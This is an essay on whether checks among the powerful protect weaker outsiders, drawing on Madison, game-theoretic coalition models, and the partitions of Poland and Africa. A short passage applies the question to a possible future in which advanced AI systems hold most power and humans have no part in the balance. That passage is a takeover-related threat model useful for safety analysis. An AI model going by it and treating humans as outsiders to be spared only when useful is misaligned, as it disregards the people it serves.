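# Whether balance-of-power institutions protect the weaker from the stronger

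## What the question is, and why it is open

A balance-of-power institution is an arrangement in which several power-holders can block or punish one another. Examples include separate branches of government, rival parties and rival states. The usual argument for these arrangements is that they stop any one power-holder from crushing the rest. It is much less clear what they do for people who live under them but hold no power in them, such as colonial subjects, slaves or adults without a vote.

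The best-known statement of the theory comes from *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Internal evidence suggests that Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* (1788), though Hamilton also claimed it. The essay promised that the Constitution would guard society against its rulers and guard one part of society against the "injustice of the other part". Whether the second promise covers everybody, as it seems to, depends on how the protection is supposed to work.

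### Madison's two mechanisms

A constitution can assign separate powers to a legislature, an executive and the courts, but writing this down will not stop one branch from taking over the others. Madison wanted the people who hold each office to have both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and they should not depend on another branch for their pay. Because an elected legislature tends to dominate, he wanted to split it into two houses chosen in different ways. The federal system added further checks, since the state and national governments would each check the other as well as itself. These arrangements do not require good character, because a senator who cares only about his own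 standing still has a reason to defend the Senate, and the public gets some liberty as a by-product.

Rivalry between branches helps less when most voters want something unjust, because the same majority can elect people to every branch. Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787) deals with this problem. He defines a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. A minority faction can make trouble, but the majority will outvote it, so the dangerous kind is a majority faction. His example was taxation, where every shilling the majority loads onto the minority is a shilling the majority keeps.

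Madison saw no way to remove the causes of faction short of abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he looked for a way to control its effects. He didn't expect conscience to control them, because he thought moral and religious motives restrain individuals poorly and grow weaker as groups get larger.

Madison relied on the size of the republic. "Extend the sphere", he argued, and it takes in more interests and sects, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading other people's rights. Those who do share one will live further apart and find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that people who know their purpose is unjust are wary of telling others about it, and that this distrust grows with the number whose help they need. He concluded in the later essay that a majority in a large republic would seldom combine on any basis except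 justice and the general good.

Madison considered a different solution, a hereditary or self-appointed authority above all the factions. He called it precarious because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone.

### Who is inside

Both mechanisms depend on the threatened party already having a place in the system. The Senate can resist a president because the president needs its votes. Creditors have some safety from debtors because creditors vote too, and a coalition that robs them this year may want their support next year. Even the definition of a faction describes the individuals it harms as "other citizens".

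The dominant group is the parties that hold most of the power and check one another. An insider is a party with a vote, veto, office or army that counts within the institution. An outsider is a weaker party that is subject to the dominant group's decisions but has no such vote, veto, office or army. Outsiders may be the majority, and in many colonies they far outnumbered the people who ruled them. A minority may also be insiders, as creditors were. A party can be an insider in one institution and an outsider to another. For example, a propertied colonist in Massachusetts in 1770 was an insider in the colony's own politics but an outsider to the British Parliament.

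Madison's notes of his *Speech in the Federal Convention, June 6, 1787* list historical oppressions of both insiders and outsiders. The insiders include rich and poor, creditors and debtors, and patricians and plebeians. The outsiders include the provinces that Rome, Athens and Carthage ruled, the American colonies under Parliament, and people held in bondage on the ground of a "mere distinction of colour". The speech offers one remedy for all of them, which is to enlarge the sphere so that it contains a greater variety of factions. That makes sense for creditors and debtors, but much less for a Roman province, because more variety among the factions in Rome would not have given the province a vote in any of them.

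Mary Sarah Bilder, a law professor who studied the manuscript, suggests in *What Did the Constitutional Convention Do with Slavery?* (2017) that Madison may have written the line about colour while revising his notes in 1789 or 1790, rather than in 1787. She points out that none of the other four or five note-takers recorded it, and that it is on a sheet that differs from those around it. She also observes that the line describes slavery without proposing to end it.

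In the Convention records, Bilder does find Madison treating slavery as a problem of votes. In July 1787 he suggested that one house of Congress represent the states by their free inhabitants and the other by their whole population, including slaves. He hoped this would bring North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia into line with the three largest states and defeat the plan to give every state an equal vote in the Senate. His proposal failed. If it had succeeded, enslaved people would have been counted to strengthen a coalition in which they had no say.

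Checks among insiders can still be of some use to outsiders. A law that harms outsiders has to get through the same houses and past the same vetoes as any other law, and insiders who often disagree may fail to pass it. This helps outsiders when they are tolerably well off and the danger is a new law. But the same vetoes also stop laws that would help outsiders, so a deadlocked legislature does nothing for someone who is already enslaved.

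A worse possibility, which follows from Madison's own remark about shillings, is that the checks that keep insiders from robbing one another would push them towards robbing outsiders. A faction that takes from outsiders, unlike one that takes from creditors, doesn't make enemies of people with votes, and it can share the proceeds with its rivals. Outsiders may then be the one target on which otherwise divided insiders can agree. We can't tell from theory alone how often this effect outweighs the benefit of gridlock.

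### Checks within a state and balances among states

The phrase "balance of power" covers two different situations. Rivals within a state share a constitution, and a common authority can usually enforce a decision on the loser. Independent states have no such authority, so each has only its own arms and allies to restrain the others.

Madison wrote in *The Federalist 43* (1788) that the national government would protect every state in the Union from invasion, including attacks by its more powerful neighbours. If two factions in one state took up arms, representatives of the other states could act as umpires. He recognised that independent nations had no such protection, and wished for an equally effective project for the peace of all mankind. The small American states also had equal votes in the Senate, which the Constitution shielded from ordinary amendment, whereas a small European kingdom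 relied on its army and on promises its neighbours might not keep.

Such a kingdom, though weak, was at least part of the European balance, while other peoples were outside it altogether. In *No. 11* of the same series, Hamilton wrote that Europe had "by force and by fraud" extended its dominion over Africa, Asia and America. European states were checking one another during much of this expansion, so their rivalry did not prevent it. Rivalry might have slowed some conquests and sped up others, as each power tried to take territory before its rivals did.

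### Five routes to protection

If a check among the strong is to protect an outsider, the protection has to reach the outsider somehow. There are five plausible routes.

1. The outsider gets a vote or veto of its own, and so becomes an insider. When the sale of an inherited house needs every heir's signature, the poorest heir can refuse a bad price.
2. Recruitment means that one insider gives the outsider rights or protection in order to gain an ally against another insider. One of two feuding restaurant partners promises the waiters written contracts if they will come with her when the business splits.
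3. Leverage is the cost that the weaker party can impose by resisting, leaving or withholding its work. A fruit grower treats his pickers decently in harvest week because they could walk off and leave the crop to rot.
4. The precedent argument is the claim that insiders will spare an outsider because each fears that a rule broken against the weak will next be broken against itself. A flat-owner objects when the building's committee evicts a lodger without notice, since the committee might try the same thing on her.
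5. A sympathizer is an insider who defends the outsider out of moral concern and not for gain. A manager argues for the cleaners' sick pay although she will get nothing out of it.

These routes depend on different conditions, so they can fail in different ways. A vote does little for a party that is always outvoted. To benefit much from its vote, the party has to be pivotal, meaning that it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Formal work on coalitions defines this condition exactly.

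Insiders have reason to recruit outsiders only when a contest is close enough for the outsiders' help to matter. Madison wrote that people whom a state's constitution kept from voting might change the outcome of an armed struggle, and that the enslaved, whom regular government treated as less than human, could in civil violence "give a superiority of strength to any party" they joined. He presented this as a danger and a reason for a national government able to put down insurrections. Bilder reads a similar remark in Madison's notes from before the Convention as a possible reference to slave rebellion, and connects it with his fears in the 1770s, after Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, had offered freedom to rebels' slaves who would fight for the Crown. Insiders who see recruitment coming therefore have a shared reason to prevent it. The better a constitution keeps the peace,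 the fewer violent contests outsiders can be recruited into, although competition for votes might give them peaceful chances.

Unlike the other sources of protection, leverage doesn't require a balance of power. Even a master with no rivals needs workers to bring in his harvest. Rivalry among the strong can add to leverage by giving the weaker party somewhere else to go. But where a group was safe mainly because its rulers needed its work, the balance of power doesn't explain its safety, which would last only as long as the rulers needed the work.

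*The Federalist 51* contains an early form of the precedent argument. Madison reasoned that without government even strong individuals are unsure of their position, and that this uncertainty leads them to accept a government that protects the weak as well as themselves. He expected powerful factions to eventually reach the same view. The argument depends almost entirely on this uncertainty. A debtor might be a creditor in ten years, and a member of today's majority might be in tomorrow's minority, but a white planter in Virginia had very little reason to think that he would ever be a slave. The argument is therefore weak where the line between insiders and outsiders follows something as visible and fixed as skin colour, because insiders have little reason to believe it could move.

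Madison doubted that conscience restrains large groups, which is a reason not to expect much from sympathizers. His remark about distrust suggests they could matter a little more than he admitted, because people planning something they know to be wrong can't be sure who will expose them. That only helps if insiders already regard the treatment of the outsider as wrong. Checks and balances can also give a few sympathizers influence beyond their numbers, if one of them holds a veto or a seat on a court.

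Real cases mix these routes, and it is often hard to tell which one produced the protection. A legislator who votes to enfranchise a new group may act both from conscience and in the hope of gaining supporters, but he will probably cite only his conscience. A useful test is whether the protection would have survived if the outsider had less to offer.

### Humans as the outsiders

That test is why people now ask the question about humanity as a whole. Advanced AI here means systems that outperform people at most tasks on which wealth, force and government depend. If such systems held most of the power and checked one another, as some proposals envisage, people might have no part in that balance and little work to withhold. AI has not reached that point. In Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models were tried on real tasks from the research organisation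 Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But AI systems are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

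## When rivals would spare a weaker party: three models

Evenly matched rivals sometimes badly need a weaker party's help, and sometimes can do without it and divide up that party's property. Political scientists and economists have built models to predict which to expect under a given division of power. The models assume that all parties are self-interested, so any protection for the weaker party doesn't depend on sympathy.

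### Pivotal states

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook (1986) treat world politics as a contest over a fixed stock of resources. Every state knows what the others hold, and any group of states can form a coalition. A coalition with more than half of all resources can take whatever it likes from the rest, though no single state starts with that much. Leaders want as many resources as possible but put their own country's survival first.

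In this model, a state is pivotal if it lifts at least one coalition from half of the resources or less to more than half. A pivotal state can survive because some other state needs it. The others can eliminate a state that is not pivotal.

Suppose that four states hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 units out of 100. Any two of the three larger states have enough to win, since even 30 and 25 make 55. None of these coalitions needs the smallest state, and it can't make a single larger state win, since even 40 and 5 make only 45. It is therefore never pivotal. If the others agree to split its 5 units, it can't offer any of them a winning alliance in exchange for backing out. Three neighbours divided Poland in a similar way in the late eighteenth century.

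If the four states instead have 48, 26, 21 and 5 units, the smallest is no richer than before, but the largest can win with its help, with 53 units, and cannot win alone. The two middle states have only 47 between them, so they also need the smallest state to beat the largest. The state with 5 can therefore tip exactly two coalitions, its pairing with the largest state and the alliance of the three smaller ones. The state with 26 can also tip exactly two, its own pairing with the largest state and the same three-way alliance, so 5 units are worth as much as 26 in forming a winning coalition.

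This could save the smallest state. Suppose the states with 48 and 21 units plan to divide it between them. The smallest state can offer 2 of its units to the largest, bringing that state to exactly 50. The other three then also hold 50 together, so neither side has the majority it needs to defeat the other. The largest state would need a partner to attack, but no state should join it, because any further gain would take the largest state past 50 and let it take everything from everyone, including its partner. The smallest state therefore survives with 3 units.

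The weaker state has kept its independence but lost some of its wealth, and the theory treats these as separate matters. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call an international system stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability, a stricter standard, requires that shares of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others. *The Balance of Power* (1989) concludes that both kinds of stability are possible, but they can depend a good deal on luck. Suppose 4 units move from the largest state in the second example to the next largest, which gives 44, 30, 21 and 5. The two middle states now have 51 between them, and the largest and smallest have only 49. The smallest state is no longer pivotal, even though it lost nothing in the transfer and may have had no say in it.

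The simple model also leaves out economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography, which Ordeshook and colleagues add. These factors can help or hurt small states. If conquering the smallest state would cost more than the 5 units it holds, nobody gains by doing it, which gives that state leverage even if it is never pivotal. But a state with enough resources to tip the balance may be too far from the fighting to send an army. Growth can also end a state's pivotal position without anyone attacking it.

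Everything so far also assumes that states help only those whose strength they need. Under collective security, states agree to punish any aggressor, whoever the victim is, so a state that is never pivotal could be safe too. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models conflict with no outside power to enforce agreements, to find out when a balance of power or collective security keeps every state sovereign. Collective security requires more of strong states, since each has to defend a state it doesn't need in the expectation that the others will do the same. A state that begins to doubt the others has less reason to take part.

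### Coalitions that can turn on their own members

A weak party that joins the winning side also has to worry about what its partners will do after they win. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which covers regimes where nobody can make a binding promise not to purge a colleague.

Each party in this model has a fixed amount of power, which it can't give away. In the simplest version, a coalition with more than half of the remaining parties' total power can expel the rest. Expelled parties never return, and their power disappears with them. The members of the final coalition share the spoils in proportion to their power.

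A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it both has more than half of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, so we have to work upwards from the smallest coalitions:

1. One party alone is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel it.
2. Two parties are self-enforcing only if they are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger has more than half of the pair's power and expels the weaker.
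3. Three parties of different strengths are self-enforcing if none of them has more than half of the trio's power. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it refuses.

The ruling coalition is the least powerful self-enforcing coalition that has more than half of all the power. Its members prefer it because each gets a larger share when the coalition's total power is smaller. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

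Suppose that four parties have powers of 6, 8, 10 and 1. The total is 25, so a coalition needs more than 12.5 to win. If the weakest party's power is 3 instead of 1, the total is 27 and a coalition needs more than 13.5. In both cases, no party can win alone and no pair is self-enforcing, so the remaining candidates are coalitions of three.

| Weakest party has | Trio | Total power | Half of it | Strongest member | Self-enforcing? |
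| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6, 8, 10 | 24 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | No |
| 1 | 1, 6, 10 | 17 | 8.5 | 10 | No |
| 1 | 1, 8, 10 | 19 | 9.5 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 6, 8, 10 | 24 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 3, 6, 8 | 17 | 8.5 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 3, 6, 10 | 19 | 9.5 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 3, 8, 10 | 21 | 10.5 | 10 | Yes |

When the weakest party has 1 unit of power, the only self-enforcing trio is the parties with 6, 8 and 10, which together hold 24 of the 25 units and expel the weakest. When the weakest party has 3 units, there are three self-enforcing trios, each with more than half of the 27 units. The trio with the least power is the parties with 3, 6 and 8, which together hold 17 units, so the weakest party stays and the trio expels the strongest.

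The party with 6 keeps the weakest party safe. It could join the party with 8 to expel both of the others, since together they have 14 units, but it would then be alone with the party with 8, which would expel it. So it keeps the party with 3 for its own protection. The party with 8 would like to expel the party with 6 and could do so with the weakest party's help, but the weakest party can see that it would be next. This is a version of recruitment, and it doesn't depend on goodwill toward the weakest party.

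When the other parties have powers of 6, 8 and 10, the weakest party stays if its power is at least 2 (and less than 6), because 2 is the gap between 6 and 8. It needs enough power to close the gap between two rivals, which a party with no power can't do. The power needed could be very little if the rivals are nearly equal. If the party with 6 had 7.5 instead, even a party with 1 would survive.

The party with 3 is not pivotal at the start by Niou and Ordeshook's test, because the parties with 6 and 8 have more than half without it, and 10 and 3 make only 13, which is short of half. It becomes pivotal once the strongest party has gone, and the others look ahead to that. The two models can therefore disagree about the same numbers. If the four states with 40, 30, 25 and 5 were parties in the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, the trio of 30, 25 and 5 would be self-enforcing, because no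 member has more than half of its total. The trio would expel the party with 40, and the weakest would stay. With powers of 40, 31, 24 and 5, the strongest member of the trio has more than half, and the weakest goes. A shift of one unit therefore decides whether the weakest stays, and no real politician can measure power that finely.

The models disagree partly because they treat the loser's power differently. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, states capture resources, so eliminating a neighbour makes them stronger, and a threatened state can give resources to another state in order to survive. In the model of purges, a purged colleague's power disappears. Land and money seem more likely to be captured, while a general's personal following seems more likely to disappear with him.

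The weakest party's safety in this model depends heavily on distrust among the others, which is the model's most worrying feature for an outsider. Suppose the parties with 6 and 8 units could make an enforceable agreement never to expel each other. They would no longer need the party with 3, because together they hold 14 of the 27 units, enough to expel the other two parties, and each would get a larger share of the spoils. A constitution that insiders trust works in roughly the same way. By making them safe from one another, it can remove their reason for keeping a weak ally.

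A constitution could also cover the weak party, which would then be better off than it was under mutual suspicion. But somebody has to want to include the weak party, and by then it has less to offer.

### Whether one group resists the abuse of another

The precedent argument holds that insiders will include the weak party anyway, out of self-interest. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) provides tools for testing this argument. The paper starts from the problem that a government strong enough to protect rights is also strong enough to violate them. Limits on rulers last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that rulers do better by respecting them. This depends on whether citizens will act together against a violation, which Weingast treats as a coordination problem.

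A ruler faces two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first and may abuse one group, both or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

The payoffs below are made up for illustration and are not Weingast's own. If there is no abuse, the ruler gets 2 and each group gets 8. Successful abuse takes 3 units from a group and gives the ruler 2, and the remaining unit is wasted. Resisting costs a group 1 unit whether or not it works. If both groups resist, the abuse fails and the ruler loses office. If the ruler abuses only A, the payoffs are:

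| Response | Ruler | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither resists | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Only A resists | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Only B resists | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If they play only once, B has no reason to help, because whatever A does, B gets 8 by standing aside and 7 by resisting. A can see this and gives in too, because resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler gets 4, which is better than the 2 it would get by behaving.

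Abusing both groups at once is riskier for the ruler than abusing only one. Each group then gets 7 if both resist and 5 if it gives in, so if each expects the other to resist, both will, and the ruler loses office. The outcome in which the ruler abuses one group and leaves the other alone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Repetition makes another equilibrium possible. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, with a new ruler whenever the old one loses office, and both groups follow the rule "resist any abuse of either group". If B breaks the rule by standing aside, A will stand aside when later rulers abuse B. B then saves 1 unit today but loses 3 units in every later round. If δ is the value today of one unit next round, the later losses are worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …, which equals 3δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/4,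 and B then does at least as well by resisting. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave both alone.

This is the precedent argument in formal terms, and it looks strong with these numbers because B needs only modest patience. It remains fairly strong if B is unsure that it would be next. Let p be B's estimate of the probability that standing aside now would lead to its own abuse in every later round. The condition becomes 3pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1. If δ is 0.9, p must be at least 1/27, or just under 4%. If B cares less about the future and δ is 0.5, p must be at least a third.

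But the ruler can also pay B to stand aside. If the ruler gives B one of the 2 units it takes from A, B gets 9 today by standing aside and 7 by resisting, so the required probability doubles. The shilling that Madison's majority keeps for itself has a similar effect. If p is zero, as it more or less was for the white planter in Virginia, B has no reason to help A, however patient B is.

The bad equilibrium exists even when B is patient and frightened. If A and B each expect the other to do nothing when the ruler abuses A, doing nothing is the best choice for both. "All resist any abuse" and "the ruler abuses one group while the other acquiesces" are both equilibria of the same repeated game with the same payoffs. So showing that self-interested parties could protect a victim doesn't show that they will. This also applies to the argument that AI systems would spare human property because they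 fear for their own.

Cason and Mui tested a game of this kind in the laboratory, with people playing the leader and the two groups. When the game was played once and the groups couldn't talk, the leader left both alone in 7% of cases. Letting the groups exchange non-binding messages about whether they would resist raised this to between 25% and 37%, depending on the form of communication. The messages shouldn't have affected purely self-interested players, since the unharmed group gains nothing by helping when the game is played only once. So some of the effect probably came from players who cared about more than their own payoff. This is mildly encouraging about sympathizers, though leaders still abused at least one group in most cases.

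Repetition helped less than the theory might suggest. Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, found that repeated play alone was far from sufficient to deter the leader, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. When Cason and Mui replaced individual players with teams in a later experiment, the rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer abuse stayed the same. Outsiders often live apart from insiders, speak another language or have no safe way to contact them, so the communication that helped in the laboratory may be missing where outsiders need it most.

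The game is also hard to apply to outsiders because the victim, A, is needed to stop the ruler. Suppose there is a third group, C, whose resistance makes no difference, and A and B can still stop any abuse by acting together. They could adopt the rule "resist any abuse of A, B or C", which keeps C safe if A and B each believe that breaking it would expose them to later abuse. But they could equally adopt "resist any abuse of A or B" and ignore what happens to C. A and B get 8 in every round under either rule, and more under the second if the ruler shares what it takes from C.

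The precedent argument therefore holds only if insiders fear broken rules and can't settle on a rule that covers only themselves. A religious minority with seats in parliament, for example, may want a broad rule because it isn't sure a narrow one would cover it. A group may also struggle to agree on whom a narrow rule should cover. But where everyone can see the difference between insiders and outsiders, a narrow rule is easy to state and police. Insiders who depend on the law for their own safety may even help enforce the parts that harm outsiders, to avoid weakening the rest.

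If several equilibria are possible, something besides the payoffs has to decide between them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people tend to settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out and that each therefore expects the others to choose. Myerson applies this to politics in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, suggesting that a shared idea of justice can pick out the focal equilibrium. Moral beliefs could then change what selfish people do, because each person can infer from them what the others are likely to resist. This gives sympathizers a larger role than Madison allowed them, since they can help an outsider by changing what insiders expect of one another. But a shared idea of justice that excludes the outsider can pick out an equilibrium just as well.

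Weingast applies his model to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which England's political elite replaced James II with William and Mary. Charles II had earlier used Tory support to drive the rival Whigs out of many town governments. James then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties joined against him. The settlement of 1689 listed things that a king must not do, so both parties could recognise a violation. But it did not protect everyone equally, since it barred Catholics from the throne and recognised a right to keep arms only for Protestant subjects.

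## Weak states among great powers: Poland and Africa

In the eighteenth century Poland-Lithuania, a union of two countries under one elected king, lay between three stronger rivals, Russia, Prussia and Austria. All three took parts of it in 1772, Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795. The historian Jerzy Lukowski notes that the partitions removed a state larger than France from the map, whereas some form of Germany and Italy survived the wars of the next twenty years. The three powers kept a rough balance among themselves throughout by sharing out Polish land.

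### The partitions of Poland

Poland was large but badly defended. Its nobles elected the king, and any single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel the laws it had passed. This *liberum veto* was an extreme check, and it protected each noble from the king and the other nobles. But it made new taxes very hard to pass, and a foreign government could block a reform by bribing one deputy. In 1717 parliament limited the army to 24,000 men. Prussia, with far fewer people, had an army several times that size.

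The first partition of Poland grew out of Russia's war with the Ottoman Empire. Russia was winning and had occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman provinces on the lower Danube. Austria threatened to fight rather than let Russia stay there. Frederick II of Prussia was Russia's ally and might have had to join such a war. He had also long wanted the strip of Polish land that separated two parts of his kingdom. To avoid war, the three powers agreed that Russia would give up the two provinces and take Polish land instead, and that Prussia and Austria would take some too. They signed treaties to this effect in August 1772. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory and about a third of its people.

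The shares look unequal by population, since Austria gained about 2.6 million people, Russia about 1.3 million and Prussia only about 600,000. Yet Frederick called his share one of the most important acquisitions Prussia could have made. In a passage from his works that Fordham University reproduces, he explained that it joined Pomerania to East Prussia and gave him control of the Vistula, where he could collect tolls on all of Poland's river trade. The powers were trying to equalize their gains in strength, which they could only estimate.

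Poland's prospects improved for a while when its neighbours quarrelled. In 1790 Prussia, wanting support against Russia and Austria, promised to defend Poland if another state attacked it. The Poles used this opportunity to adopt a constitution in May 1791 that abolished the *liberum veto* and made the throne hereditary. When Russia invaded a year later, Prussia refused to help. It was by then at war with France and wanted Polish land as payment for its costs, and in January 1793 it agreed with Russia on a second partition. Austria got no land this time, only a promise of support for its plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium) for Bavaria, and the exchange never happened. After Russian and Prussian troops had put down a Polish uprising in 1794, all three powers divided the rest of Poland. In 1797 they agreed never to use the name of the Kingdom of Poland in their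 titles.

### Compensation

Diplomats called this practice compensation. If one power gained territory, its rivals expected gains of similar value so that it wouldn't pull ahead of them. The land had to come from another state, and a weak neighbour could resist least. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, Poland was probably not pivotal, since no two of the three powers needed its small army to defeat the third.

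Compensation also gave each power a reason to take part even if it would have preferred to leave Poland alone. Maria Theresa, who ruled Austria, complained in a letter in the same Fordham collection that "this unfortunate partition of Poland" was taking years off her life. Her scruples had limits, since Austria had already occupied a Polish border district in 1769. But if she had refused, Russia and Prussia might have gone ahead without her and grown while Austria did not. She signed, and Austria took more people than either of them. A sympathetic power that stands aside falls behind its rivals, and the victim may gain nothing from it.

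According to the precedent argument, other states should have objected. Lukowski writes that the first partition alarmed the weaker states of Europe, although many observers mostly blamed the Poles themselves. The states with most reason to fear the precedent were the least able to oppose it. Britain and France could have made trouble for the three powers, but neither did much.

The historian Paul Schroeder saw the partitions of Poland as a normal product of eighteenth-century balance-of-power politics. He argued that the statesmen who made peace in 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, replaced that politics with one that relied more on shared rules and treaty rights. Other historians think that a balance of power still kept the peace after 1815, helped by the monarchs' common fear of revolution. If Schroeder is right, rivalry among the great powers did less to help small states survive in nineteenth-century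 Europe. Under either interpretation, the 1815 settlement failed to protect Poland, which the peacemakers divided again.

Lawyers came to regard the partitions as a classic case of illegal conquest. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) quotes an English jurist who wrote in 1854 that great jurists of all countries had condemned them. The condemnation did not change who ruled Warsaw, but the war that broke out between the partitioning powers in 1914 did. Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom in 1916, partly in the hope of recruiting Polish soldiers, and Poland became independent in 1918, after all three empires had collapsed. Recruitment therefore eventually helped the Poles, but only once the balance had broken down.

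### The partition of Africa

European states ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths of it by 1914, when Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent states left. People often say that the European states divided the continent at the Berlin Conference, which German chancellor Otto von Bismarck hosted from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference* lists 14 participating states. One was the Ottoman Empire, which had African possessions, but no government based in Africa took part.

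The conference decided less than its reputation suggests. The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* covered six subjects:

- free trade in the Congo basin
- the slave trade
- the neutrality of territories in the Congo basin
- navigation on the Congo
- navigation on the Niger
- rules for future occupation of the African coast

Under these last rules, a power that claimed a new stretch of coast had to notify the other signatories. If it occupied the coast, it also had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and free trade. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* points out that this duty of "effective occupation" covered only the coast, and that European powers often claimed land in the interior without meeting it.

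Governments divided the continent and drew its colonial borders mainly in agreements between two powers at a time, most of them made after the conference. The delegates did neither. But during the conference, and outside the Act, several powers recognised the association through which King Leopold II of Belgium claimed the Congo.

The signatories promised to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" and to improve their conditions of life, but gave Africans no way to complain if a power broke this promise. An American delegate, John Kasson, suggested that powers should need the inhabitants' consent before taking their land, but the conference declined to take a position on it. Leopold's agents then ran the Congo on forced labour, and a great many Congolese died. Reformers abroad campaigned against him until the Belgian parliament took the colony from him in 1908, though the Congo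 remained a colony until 1960.

In their bargains after the conference, governments compensated one another for gains in Africa. In 1890 Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar in exchange for Heligoland, a British island in the North Sea. France objected because it and Britain had promised each other in 1862 to respect Zanzibar's independence. Britain satisfied the French by accepting a French protectorate over Madagascar. France thus benefited from the 1862 promise, but the promise did not protect Zanzibar.

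Rivalry among European powers probably sped up the conquest of Africa. Britain had often been content with trade and informal influence, but it annexed more once other powers began to claim territory from which they might exclude British merchants. Africans would not necessarily have been safe from a single dominant European power, however. It might have moved more slowly, but it would have had the same weapons and no rival to satisfy.

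Colonial powers were much more careful with one another. Goettlich finds that no European state conquered territory from another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, even though European states fought many wars within Europe then and had often fought over colonies in the previous century. In 1898 British and French expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and both governments argued at length that they were not trespassing on the other's land. Britain openly argued in part that it had legal title because it had conquered the Mahdist state, the African state that had governed Sudan.

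Goettlich argues that Europeans observed this "etiquette of thieves" because they regarded one another as civilized and bound by law, but did not think the law protected people they considered barbarous. The balance of military power must also explain some of the restraint. France gave way at Fashoda because, as Goettlich acknowledges, it was unprepared to fight Britain. And Europeans had less reason to fight over each other's land as long as Africans held land that was easier to take.

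But colonists also appear to have seen a common interest against the people they ruled. When the First World War began, officials and settlers in British and German East Africa tried to keep the colonies neutral. Goettlich notes that both colonies had faced uprisings in 1905, and that a war among Europeans could have set off more. The attempt failed, mainly because London opposed it.

The Ottoman Empire had an army and an acknowledged role in the European balance, but it still did not get an insider's protection. The great powers committed to its territorial integrity in 1856. After Russia defeated it in 1878, they negotiated much of the settlement without it, and Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia while Britain took over Cyprus. Goettlich describes the 1856 commitment as a policy of using the empire to preserve the balance, which other powers could drop when dividing the empire suited them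 better.

### Why Belgium, Siam and Ethiopia survived

Belgium broke away from the Dutch kingdom in 1830. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia recognised it as an independent and permanently neutral state. Britain didn't want a strong rival, France above all, on the coast opposite its own, and the French preferred a neutral neighbour to a hostile one. French diplomats had raised the possibility of a partition, but this was hard to reconcile with Britain's aim of keeping the other great powers out. Compensation works only if each rival can be given something that makes up for what the others get.

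The guarantee held in 1870, when France and Prussia were at war. Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever violated its neutrality, and neither did. In 1914 Germany invaded anyway, because its plan for defeating France quickly required a march through Belgium. The invasion brought Britain into the war, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918. So the guarantee worked for 75 years, and when it failed it still gave Belgium powerful allies, which the Poles of 1795 had lacked. Belgium was also a colonial power by 1914, and Goettlich reports that, while being invaded, it ordered its forces in Africa not to attack the neighbouring German colonies, to try to keep to the Berlin Act's neutrality provisions.

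Siam, now Thailand, lay between the British in Burma and Malaya and the French in Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to the land east of the Mekong, which is most of modern Laos. Three years later Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, the heart of the kingdom, without the other's consent. They made no such promise about the outlying provinces, and by 1909 Siam had ceded more land to both.

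Rivalry helped Siam because each empire preferred a buffer to a long border with the other. British merchants already traded there on favourable terms, so Britain had less to gain from annexation. King Chulalongkorn's policies probably mattered too. He built a central administration that could govern the provinces and hired advisers from several countries, which left both empires with fewer excuses to intervene. It is hard to say how much his reforms would have protected Siam if it had bordered only one empire.

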